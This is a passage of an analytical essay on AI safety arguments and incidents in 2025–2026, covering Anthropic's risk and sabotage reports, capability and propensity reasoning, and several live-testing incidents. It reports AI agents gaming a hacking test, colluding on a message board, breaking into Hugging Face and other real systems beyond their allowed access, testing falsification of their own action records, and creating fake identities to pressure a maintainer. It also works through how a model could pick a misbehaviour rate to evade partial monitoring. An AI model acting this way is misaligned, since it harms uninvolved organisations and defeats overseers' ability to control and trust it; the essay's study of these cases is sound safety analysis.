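A developer could see misconduct rise sharply after an upgrade even if training had not made the model any more willing to use harmful shortcuts. In a hypothetical example, a weak model and a stronger one are both willing to use a harmful shortcut one time in ten when they notice one. If the weak model notices a shortcut in 1 per cent of tasks and succeeds in 10 per cent of its attempts to use one, it causes harm in one task out of 10,000. If the stronger model notices a shortcut in half its tasks and succeeds in 80 per cent of its attempts, it causes harm in one task out of 25, or 400 times as often.

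Greater capability can also make misbehavior less likely. A model that understands what a tool does can better avoid one with a misleading name, and a model that is good at its job has less reason to take forbidden shortcuts, because it can more often find a permitted way to finish. In PropensityBench the permitted way never works, so the test can't detect this second benefit.

Capability also affects which tasks people give a model. In Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' terms, the model's propensity $\theta$ may stay the same while the limits of the acceptable band change. For example, a slight tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge does little damage in a trivia game but could be well outside the acceptable band in an agent that runs a chemical plant.

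And $t$ may not stay fixed, since instrumental convergence implies that it could rise as a model gets better at planning. PropensityBench can't test this because it gives the model a ready-made harmful plan. A test would need models with similar training but different ability, tasks in which they could find such a plan themselves, and a record of how often each model found the plan and how often it acted on it.

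## 2025 to 2026: safety arguments for models capable of serious harm

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 safeguards in its policy, because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. In July OpenAI similarly treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and operate a computer, as "High" in biology. This rating means the system might give a novice real help in creating a known threat.

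Both decisions were precautions. Neither company claimed to have shown that a novice could make a weapon with its model. Each company no longer had evidence that its model was harmless, but had gained little evidence that it was dangerous. The evidence about hacking is more direct. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest rating, "Critical", in September 2026, and the model later succeeded in every completed run on AISI's hardened range.

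### Safeguards in place of inability

If a model is capable and one of its users is malicious, safety from misuse depends on the model's refusals and the safeguards around it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the safeguards against known chemical and biological weapons. Classifiers, separate programs that check conversations as they happen, block dangerous material. Anthropic also runs a bug bounty for people who find ways past the classifiers, vets customers who need an exemption, and guards the model's weights against theft. Anthropic rated the remaining risk "very low but not negligible".

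Safety arguments in this period still relied partly on models' lack of dangerous capabilities. Claude Sonnet 4 was noticeably weaker at biology and chemistry than the newer Opus 4.6, and Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 under the lighter ASL-2 safeguards.

Unlike an argument that a model can't design a pathogen, an argument from safeguards can fail because of an ordinary mistake, such as forgetting to switch on a filter. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an access path to several Anthropic models stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it led to Mythos Preview running without the classifiers that block biological requests. Anthropic closed the path the day it found out, and nobody took the weights.

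### Where Anthropic still claimed inability

The February report covers four threats, and the main argument differs between them.

| Threat | Anthropic's rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model | Very low but not negligible | No sign of dangerous goals, weak deception, monitoring |
| Automated research | Very low | Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate it fully |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Classifiers, access controls and security |
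| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Opus 4.6 could not help enough |

For the threat with the worst rating, Anthropic relied on an argument from inability. It judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet help well-resourced groups produce novel weapons, or give novices enough help to develop them. The only mitigation it listed was to keep monitoring the model's capabilities. The rating presumably reflects in part the size of the possible harm, since Anthropic had in mind weapons far worse than COVID-19. But an argument from inability is not necessarily more reassuring than one from safeguards, especially when nobody knows exactly what capabilities the model would need.

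By June the argument had weakened. In its system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic accepted that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but judged that it had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons. Anthropic had revised that threshold two weeks earlier. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, a model crosses the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there may be only hundreds.

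Anthropic said it revised the threshold to track the threat better. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a review of the company's August report, Mowshowitz thought it was reasonable to prioritize the scenario in which a model replaces scarce experts, but worried about considering only that scenario. A model that made an existing team of experts much faster might not meet the new threshold. The new threshold may be more sensible, but a finding that a model lacks a capability is less convincing when the developer has just redefined that capability.

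For automated research, by contrast, Anthropic still judged in February that Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold, then defined as the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. But it admitted that this was becoming difficult to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It had therefore stopped relying on that judgment and committed to writing a report on sabotage for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

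The threshold in Version 3.4 is more demanding. A model must be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI must plausibly account for a doubling in the rate of progress. Mowshowitz reports that on a test of how well models substitute for the company's researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8 per cent and an unreleased internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent. A model that falls well short of replacing every researcher can still do enough of the research to corrupt it, so its inability to replace them all gives little protection against sabotage.

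### Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy

The third version of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the earlier versions, Anthropic had committed to reducing its own models' risks to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. Version 3 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company no longer promises to follow the recommendations alone. Its reasoning was that if one careful developer stops, the least careful ones set the pace. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that the company also committed to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months.

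The new policy organizes its recommendations around arguments for safety, whereas the old one used levels with fixed safeguards. For misalignment, a developer needs such an argument once people rely heavily on its AI systems and the systems have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the systems *could* carry out sabotage that irreversibly raises the odds of a global catastrophe, if something directed them towards it.

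This is close to the 2023 heuristic of classifying a model by what it could do if it were misaligned. The model's actual propensities matter only in the safety argument that follows. Anthropic expects that argument to rely heavily at first on the models' limited capabilities. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, it would also draw on restrictions on what models can access, monitoring, and evidence that they lack the propensity to deceive, manipulate or sabotage.

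If AI systems come to do most of the research at a company, they may also produce much of the evidence about their own safety. In that case, Anthropic recommends very high standards of evidence and a careful analysis of whether the systems could have manipulated that evidence.

### Access as a further condition

Anthropic's misalignment threshold depends on what a model has access to, or its affordances, as well as on its abilities. The psychologist James Gibson coined the word "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, such as a branch that a bird can perch on. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023), Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research used it for the resources and opportunities a system has for influencing the world. They seem to have been the first to treat affordances as a separate factor alongside a system's capabilities and propensities. Shevlane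 and colleagues had listed similar deployment variables a few months earlier, but only in an appendix.

Sharkey and colleagues distinguished what a system can do with its current affordances from what it could do after gaining more. For example, a model with no internet access can't send an email, but if it can persuade a user to run a program that connects it to the internet, it could then send one. A tester who looks only at the model's current permissions will miss this.

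Affordances are worth considering separately because they are much easier to inspect and change than capability or propensity. A developer can read a list of permissions and revoke one in minutes, whereas changing a propensity means more training and another round of uncertain tests. But affordances depend partly on capability. People give more access to models that do good work, and a model that is good at breaking into networks can give itself more access.

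The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, also treats capabilities and propensities as separate sources of risk. It lists affordances as a third source and groups them with other features of a model's setting, such as how many people use it and how much human oversight it has. Developers can choose to follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

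The code's list of propensities is broader than the one in the 2023 paper. It includes power-seeking and collusion, but also unreliability and "lawlessness", which roughly means acting without reasonable regard for legal duties that would apply to a person in the model's position. If unreliability is a propensity, then an agent that overloads a power grid by mistake has a dangerous propensity, and many of the accidents that Shevlane and colleagues excluded are in scope.

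Assessing a model for lawlessness means comparing its behavior with the law rather than with its owner's intentions. A model that breaks competition law because its owner would like it to is perfectly aligned with those intentions but still lawless. The law is probably a better standard for regulators, since it is public and a company's intentions often aren't. Under this standard, a developer can't show that a model's propensities are safe merely by showing that the model does as it is told.

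### The pilot report on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's reports on misalignment are the most detailed public attempts to argue that a capable model won't do serious harm by itself. Anthropic published the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), in October 2025 as practice. The report defines *sabotage* as a model using powerful access within an organisation to tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions in a way that raises the risk of a later catastrophe. For example, a model might alter the results of safety research, hide a flaw in code for a future model to exploit, or copy its own weights to an outside machine.

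Anthropic (2025) relied mainly on three claims about Opus 4:

- It was unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those needing more than tens of minutes of autonomous work.
- It could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, even when told to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

Only the claim about goals concerns propensity. The other two are inability claims, though narrower than developers' earlier ones. Anthropic now had to show only that Opus 4 couldn't do complicated harm without somebody noticing, rather than that it couldn't do any harm.

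Three experiments tested whether Opus 4 could act in secret. In one, SHADE-Arena, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without a monitor catching it. When Opus 4 reasoned at length before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. In another, it had to deliberately underperform at machine-learning research without alerting a weaker model monitoring it. Its attempts were generally either obvious sabotage or adequate work.

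The remaining experiment tested whether a model could choose how often to misbehave when overseers check only some of its actions. If it misbehaves too rarely, it may never do so at all. If it does so too often, a check will catch it. Suppose that it takes $N$ actions, misbehaves in each with probability $d$, and faces a check on each with probability $c$. The chance that it misbehaves at least once and nobody catches it is

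$$(1-cd)^N - (1-d)^N.$$

If a model takes 100 actions and one in ten is checked, misbehaving about once in forty actions gives it roughly a 70 per cent chance of misbehaving at least once and never being caught. The chance is 9 per cent if it misbehaves once in a thousand actions and 37 per cent if it misbehaves once in ten. Finding a good rate takes some planning, and Opus 4 did extremely poorly under the most realistic conditions. It did somewhat better when the monitored and unmonitored situations were obviously different.

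Anthropic was not very confident that these experiments had brought out Opus 4's full ability. It also considered whether the model had failed on purpose, but thought this very unlikely, because the model would have had to decide to fail without writing down any of its reasoning, and because poor reliability made people use it less, which would not help most schemes.

Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low but not completely negligible. The evidence was stronger against long schemes than against single harmful acts, which need neither planning nor much concealment. Anthropic was least able to rule out the model leaking the company's secrets, though this was also the possibility furthest removed from a catastrophe. The rating depended on the model's limited capability, its lack of stable dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and monitoring and security that, though imperfect,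 limited its opportunities to act. Anthropic warned that weakening any one of these could raise the risk substantially.

### Four claims about Claude Opus 4.6

By February 2026, Anthropic had rearranged the argument to put goals first. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 is mainly about "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", which the model would pursue flexibly across many situations while trying to keep them secret. Anthropic argued that its ordinary training was unlikely to produce such goals, that a thorough assessment had found no evidence of them, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide them from such an assessment. It added that limits on the model's hidden reasoning and long-term planning would make ambitious harm very difficult under the existing safeguards.

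Anthropic searched its training environments for tasks that might reward the pursuit of power. It gave Opus 4.5 detailed information about each environment and had the model score each one from 0 to 100 for how likely it was to encourage broad ambitions or power-seeking. Apart from a few environments where the grader failed to run, none scored above 18, and the highest scores went to sets of mathematics problems. This evidence is helpful but limited, because the grader was an Anthropic model with a similar history, and researchers don't have a precise definition of a task that is too open-ended.

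Anthropic had also tried to produce misaligned models on purpose. One behaved badly in some settings and well in others, with no consistent aim. Others lied about certain subjects but readily admitted it when pressed. Researchers got a model to keep a bad objective secret only by instilling the objective heavy-handedly and then training the model not to confess. This suggests that a small error in training probably won't produce a skilled and secretive schemer. However, the experiments mostly used weaker models, from Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4.

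Anthropic also relied on its experience with earlier models. People had used Opus 4.5 widely, including for important work, without finding signs of coherent dangerous goals, and Opus 4.6 was trained similarly and was not dramatically more capable. Anthropic acknowledged that this reasoning can't establish in advance that all future models will be safe. A sufficiently cautious model with dangerous goals might also do nothing suspicious for months after its release to avoid being caught.

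### How the evidence of good behaviour depends on inability

The assessment of Opus 4.6 found no dangerous goals. This is good evidence about propensity only if a model with such goals would probably have revealed them, so Anthropic also needed to claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide its goals, which is a claim about capability.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance that a new model has dangerous goals. A model without them always passes the assessment. One that has them also passes if it is able to hide them, and otherwise has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If $h$ is the chance that a model with dangerous goals can hide them, then

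$$P(\text{passes} \mid \text{dangerous goals}) = h + 0.05\,(1-h).$$

Passing the assessment reduces the chance of dangerous goals from 10 per cent to about 0.8 per cent if $h$ is 2 per cent, but only to about 5.5 per cent if $h$ is 50 per cent. The model behaves the same way in the assessment in both cases.

The safety case therefore still relies on an inability argument, but one that is harder to check. An older argument might have been that a model couldn't make a weapon, which testers could examine with questions about biology. Now developers have to argue that the model couldn't deceive them, and tests of deception are the ones a deceptive model has most reason to fail deliberately. The results depend on the model trying, so the claim about its capability rests partly on a claim about its propensity, which in turn rests on the capability claim.

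This circularity does not necessarily defeat the argument, because the trend across earlier, weaker models is evidence from outside the circle. Evidence from the model's internals also depends less on what the model reveals through its behavior, although Anthropic described its work of this kind as limited and exploratory. The argument is strongest when each model is only slightly more capable than one that people already understand well.

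### METR's reviews

Anthropic gave METR an extended, unredacted version of the pilot report and let it request information directly from many parts of the company. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the pilot, METR disagreed with some details but agreed that the risk was very low. METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic, so its agreement is stronger evidence than an internal review would be, though METR depended on the company for much of its information.

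METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the report on Opus 4.6. METR again had access to the unredacted text. It thought that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly, and that further analysis would improve the report in some places. METR was confident partly because Opus 4.6 was already in public use without major incidents.

That track record is reasonable evidence because it comes from real work and so avoids many of the problems of artificial tests. But it isn't available when a developer decides whether to release a model, which is when the argument is most needed. It is also weak evidence of how the model would behave in rare situations or with access it has not yet had. A month of good behavior while people check a model's code doesn't establish how it would behave with control of a company's servers.

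### Mythos Preview: better behaved and more dangerous

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes Mythos Preview as apparently the best-aligned model the company had released, yet rates its misalignment risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

The two conclusions are compatible. Anthropic reasoned that to cause harm, a model has to attempt a harmful act and succeed at it, so a model that makes fewer attempts can still pose more risk if it succeeds more often. Mythos Preview was much better at software engineering and hacking than its predecessor, which made it better at getting around restrictions, and people at Anthropic gave it more autonomy. The company had also seen the model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions had, in rare cases, covered up what they did.

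Several of the pilot's supporting arguments had weakened. The capability gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview was larger than the gaps between previous releases, so Anthropic put less weight on continuity. It could not rule out any of the forms of sabotage based on the model's limited affordances alone, because the model already had the opportunity to carry out most of them. Anthropic also found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, which it thought were acceptable for this model but would not be for much more capable ones.

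Anthropic also considered how misalignment could arise without appearing in the data from the final stages of training. A model might keep a bad habit from its initial training on text, which Anthropic believes is why Claude models resorted to blackmail in experiments. It might learn a bad lesson from many examples that each look harmless. Or it might reason deceptively while producing answers that look good. Anthropic thought the first two would probably lead to scattered misbehaviour without a secret strategy, and so were less dangerous at current capability levels.

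The February report on Opus 4.6 counted innocent mistakes in important situations as one way a model could cause the harm, but the report on Mythos Preview excluded them, so its "very low" rating covers fewer kinds of harm. An organisation following the EU's broader list of propensities would have to consider such mistakes separately.

### The August report's product of terms

Anthropic's next full Risk Report, in August 2026, covered Mythos 5 and Model 2. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the report defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation in a particular context. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has written for its models. Under this definition, a model can be aligned in one conversation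 and misaligned in the next. This fits the evidence that propensities vary with the situation, but it makes them harder to measure because nobody can inspect every computation.

The report expresses the risk from each kind of misalignment as a product. For kind $i$, the expected catastrophic harm is

$$R_i = P_i \times H_i \times U_i,$$

where $P_i$ is the probability that the misalignment occurs, $H_i$ is the expected harm if it does, and $U_i$ is the fraction of that harm that nobody prevents. The total for the forms of sabotage that the report covers is

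$$R = R_{\text{known}} + R_{\text{pervasive}} + R_{\text{context}}.$$

Known misalignment is any misalignment that Anthropic has reason to think exists. Pervasive and context-dependent misalignment are severe kinds that it doesn't know about. Pervasive misalignment would appear across a wide range of inputs, so training or testing should reveal it, while context-dependent misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

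| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Fraction not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with probability | Low |

Most known misalignment consists of models going too far to finish a task, as in the summer's security incidents, which Anthropic regarded as misaligned but narrow in scope. This kind of misalignment is common, so Anthropic's safety argument depends on it doing little harm. For pervasive misalignment, Anthropic instead relies mainly on it being very improbable, and is much less confident that anyone would stop it.

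Unlike the formula for scheming that Balesni and colleagues proposed in 2024, this one has no separate factor for capability. Capability affects $H_i$, because a more skilful model can do more damage, and $U_i$, because it can get past more safeguards. It also affects how well Anthropic can estimate $P_i$. The report mainly argues that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on. The evidence is that they are bad at reasoning without writing their steps down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions, and choosing rare moments to act.

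Anthropic accepted that if this claim is false, many of the others fail too. There is some reason to worry about how long it will stay true. GPT-6 Astra is far better than its predecessors at controlling the form of its written reasoning. Although these are another company's models, the improvement is evidence that such abilities can advance quickly.

Mowshowitz thought the claim was probably true for now. He was less persuaded that anyone would contain pervasive misalignment, because if it existed unnoticed, Anthropic's understanding of its models would already be badly wrong. He also doubted that Anthropic's monitoring would catch as much as the report assumed, since the company had discovered break-ins by its own models only after events at OpenAI prompted a retrospective review. A trust that helps govern Anthropic could have asked for an external review of the August report but had not.

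His point about containment matters for the arithmetic. The three factors are not independent, since a model with strong covert capabilities would make all of them worse together. Suppose there is a 95 per cent chance that a model lacks such capabilities, in which case the factors are 1, 10 and 10 per cent (treating $H$ as a fraction of the worst possible harm). If it has them, the factors are 10, 50 and 80 per cent. The expected harm is then

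$$0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.04 \approx 0.21\%.$$

Averaging each factor and then multiplying the averages would give about 0.023 per cent, which is roughly nine times too low. In this example, more than 95 per cent of the risk comes from the 5 per cent chance that the central claim is wrong. The numbers are invented, but any argument in which several reassuring estimates depend on the same premise has this problem.

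### Why the rating rose from "very low" to "low"

The August report raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low". According to *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026), the report cited recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but raised the rating because it had become less certain of them. It had also become less confident that seriously misaligned models would arise only if someone deliberately trained them that way.

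There was a second reason not to rate the overall risk below "low". Anthropic separately assessed the risk that a person or an AI system had deliberately made a model misaligned, for example by tampering with its training data, and rated that risk "low". Mowshowitz pointed out that the overall risk can't be lower than this one part of it.

The incidents were evidence about how much Anthropic's tests and monitoring could miss. That makes it hard to separate uncertainty from new evidence here, although The Next Web described the change as a response to uncertainty and not to new evidence. In the invented example, if the chance that the model has strong covert capabilities rises from 5 to 10 per cent, the expected harm roughly doubles to 0.41 per cent, even though the model has not changed.

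## The incidents of 2026 and what they show about the two conditions

Between April and July 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computers of real organisations while their developers were testing the models' hacking ability. The UK's AISI found similar behaviour in its own tests. The testers had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do, but the tests also produced unplanned evidence about propensity.

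### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents that attacked it in July were taking an OpenAI test called ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to capture a hidden flag. The instructions made clear that the agent should use only that flaw and would fail if it got the flag any other way. From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of these agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access.

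*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) conducted for METR, found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on an improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

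OpenAI reported that the agents ran code on 41 of the processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets, obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, a week before OpenAI realised that its own agents might be responsible.

### Why the agents did it

The attack grew out of attempts to cheat on the test. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets are impossible to break into with the assigned flaw, so an agent with one of those targets could pass only by cheating. The agents soon worked out how to generate the correct flags. But they had read the paper and took it to mean that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. They began looking for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face largely hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

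Hundreds of agents attacked a company to get around a check that OpenAI had not switched on. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

The investigators used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' attempts. The main motive was learning about the scorer for about 60 per cent and finding solutions or attempts for about 30 per cent. OpenAI's simpler account was that the agents were cheating by looking for solutions online. Neither account includes a wish to damage Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's own analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

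Many of the agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of their task, and Wijk and colleagues found none that had concluded the attack was an intended part of it. These doubts rarely changed what the agents did. One agent did refuse to take part because the activity was malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset, calling it social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan complied. At most six agents considered alerting a human, and none tried.

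The agents also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained small, successful tests of this, but in those tests the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that the agents intended to deceive people. These findings depend heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the transcript reading and was also one of the two models in the attack. The investigators found that it often took a charitable view of the agents, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

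### What would have prevented the attack

The agents' capability was real, but some of it came from working as a group. Wijk and colleagues thought that the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. A capability test that gives one agent one task would not measure what the group can do. The number of copies and their ability to communicate are affordances, so in this case the affordances also increased the capability.

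Estimates of the agents' propensity to attack depend heavily on which agents one counts. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. But if "tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, at most about 3.5 per cent of all the agents took part. Most of the others never reached the board, so they never had to decide whether to join the attack.

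The tasks made a large difference to who got there. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent. Those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

$$\frac{0.93/198}{0.07/700} \approx 47.$$

Some of this is because agents work longer on hard tasks, and agents that did more reasoning were more likely to use the board. Even so, it is strong evidence that giving agents solvable tasks, or a way to report impossible ones, would have prevented most of the activity.

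Changing the agents' instructions might also have been enough. After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises computer systems outside its scope during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, giving the model the software and system prompt (standing instructions) that OpenAI uses in its products reduced the rate by a factor of more than 100 in the best result. Those instructions encourage a model to stay within bounds but don't remove its knowledge of hacking, so most of the reduction probably came from lower propensity. However, the software may also have changed what the model could do.

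OpenAI also found that training had strengthened the propensity. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward. Cheating and attempts to probe systems outside the task both became more common over the training runs that contributed to the research model. Better training tasks might therefore have produced a model that was just as good at hacking but less likely to attack Hugging Face.

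It would have been harder to prevent the attack by restricting affordances in advance, because OpenAI had already tried to keep the agents off the internet and they used their hacking ability to get access. Stopping the test would have worked. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, and staff traced it to agents taking ExploitGym but decided they didn't need to stop the run. In early July OpenAI found that an internal service had been compromised, fixed the weaknesses it knew about, and resumed hacking tests two days later.

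### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes six runs in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to real systems, affecting three organisations. In each run, Claude was given a capture-the-flag challenge and told in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. It did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that ran the tests. The prompt did not limit where Claude could look for the flag.

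Three models were involved, and they reacted differently to evidence that their targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company in four runs, because the fictional target had the same name as the company's website. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. In every run it eventually recognised that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.
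- **Claude Mythos 5** published a booby-trapped software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Early on, the model had written that this would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. When it worked out that the target was real, it stopped.

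These attacks needed much less capability than the one on Hugging Face. Claude used basic techniques and exploited weaknesses such as poor passwords, so a considerably weaker model might have managed some of them. The affordance, in this case the connection, was the easiest thing to change. Closing it would have prevented all six break-ins unless the models had found another way out. Anthropic saw no deliberate attempt to escape.

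Propensity is harder to judge, because the models were doing what the prompt asked in what they took to be a simulation. Attacking a fictional company in a hacking exercise isn't misaligned. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems right for the early part of each run, but it is less convincing for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the target was real.

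Mythos 5 is a more difficult case. It apparently believed that it was in a simulation, but it reached that belief by explaining away good evidence against it, and the belief allowed it to continue. If a model regularly resolves such doubts in whatever way lets it finish its task, that is a dangerous propensity even if it never knowingly attacks anyone. A single run isn't enough to establish that Mythos 5 does this regularly. Anthropic was similarly cautious about drawing conclusions from only its newest model stopping, since the three incidents were not a controlled comparison.

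### AISI's tests on the live internet

AISI tests models under permissive conditions to find out what they can do, so in the tests described in its *Incident Report*, it deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. These counts don't establish that Mythos 5 had the greater propensity, because the comparison depends on how many runs each model had, and one run can contain several actions.

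Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, describes agents that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, then created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the institute saw signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" and had not expected anything so severe.

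Willison (2026) quotes AISI's finding that the attempts failed and, as far as it knew, did no real-world harm. AISI counted attempts, which are much better evidence of propensity than successful attacks. A count of successes alone would have been zero. If the runs were independent, 10 in 122 would be consistent with an underlying rate between about 4.5 and 14.4 per cent for that mixture of models and tasks. The failures are weaker evidence about capability, because an alert maintainer can stop an attack that would have worked on someone else.

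Taking away internet access would have prevented all 19 actions, and clearer instructions might have prevented some of them. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online, one of five possible contributing factors that AISI identified. Although it is hard to believe that an agent needs a specific rule against inventing people to deceive a stranger, agents that are told to hack something but not where to stop may assume that more is permitted than they otherwise would.

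### Comparing two models in a simulation

AISI later reported on a test with only simulated targets. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A supply-chain attack reaches a target through software that the target relies on. OpenAI's hacking classifiers were off for Astra.

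It is tempting to conclude that Astra is between four and five times as willing to exceed its scope. But the rate of completed attacks is again $f \times t \times k$, and only $t$, the chance that a model tries to use an opportunity it has noticed, is a propensity. Suppose that both models notice the opportunity in every run and try to use it in 30 per cent of them. If Sol succeeds in 21 per cent of its attempts and Astra in 97.3 per cent, their rates are

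$$1 \times 0.3 \times 0.21 = 6.3\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 \times 0.3 \times 0.973 \approx 29.2\%.$$

This reproduces the whole gap without any difference in propensity. The gap would also be just as large if both models succeeded in 97.3 per cent of attempts but Sol tried in only 6.5 per cent of runs. The difference in capability probably explains much of the gap, since Astra solved AISI's hardened cyber range in every completed run and Sol never did.

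The results do put a lower limit on each of the three probabilities, because none can be greater than 1 and so each must be at least as large as their product. Astra therefore used the opportunity at least 29.2 per cent of the time when it noticed one, subject to sampling error. By the same reasoning, Sol's true propensity could be anywhere from 6.3 to 100 per cent. The test is good evidence that Astra was both able and disposed to carry out such an attack in that setting, but poor evidence that it was more disposed to do so than Sol.

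To separate the factors, AISI could count failed attempts as well as completed ones. It could also give both models permission to attack the same targets and measure how often each succeeds when it tries. The results are also harder to interpret because the targets were fake. In OpenAI's simulated coding work, Astra wrote about being in a test more than three times as often as Sol did. If Astra also recognised AISI's simulation more often, it may have attacked some targets knowing that they were harmless. As with Mythos 5, that would change what the attacks show about Astra's willingness to harm anybody.

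If both models had the same tools and network, affordance can't explain the difference between them. Limiting affordance could still have prevented the attacks, because neither model could have reached an out-of-scope target on a network with no route to one.

### Three readings of the incidents

The simplest reading of the incidents is that both of the 2023 conditions were met, on a smaller scale than Shevlane and colleagues had in mind. This reading fits the Hugging Face attack well, because the agents were skilled at cyber-offence and acted against OpenAI's intentions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. The 2023 paper recommended testing for collusion with other AI systems and for power-seeking, among other behaviours. The agents on the message board colluded a good deal, and their collection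 of credentials and access resembled power-seeking.

But in the formula $C \land (U \lor M)$, $C$ stands for capability sufficient for extreme harm, and breaking into one technology company doesn't show that a model has it. The reading also fits most of Anthropic's runs badly, because a model that attacks a real company while believing the company is fictional has made a mistake, and the 2023 paper set aside harm from mistakes.

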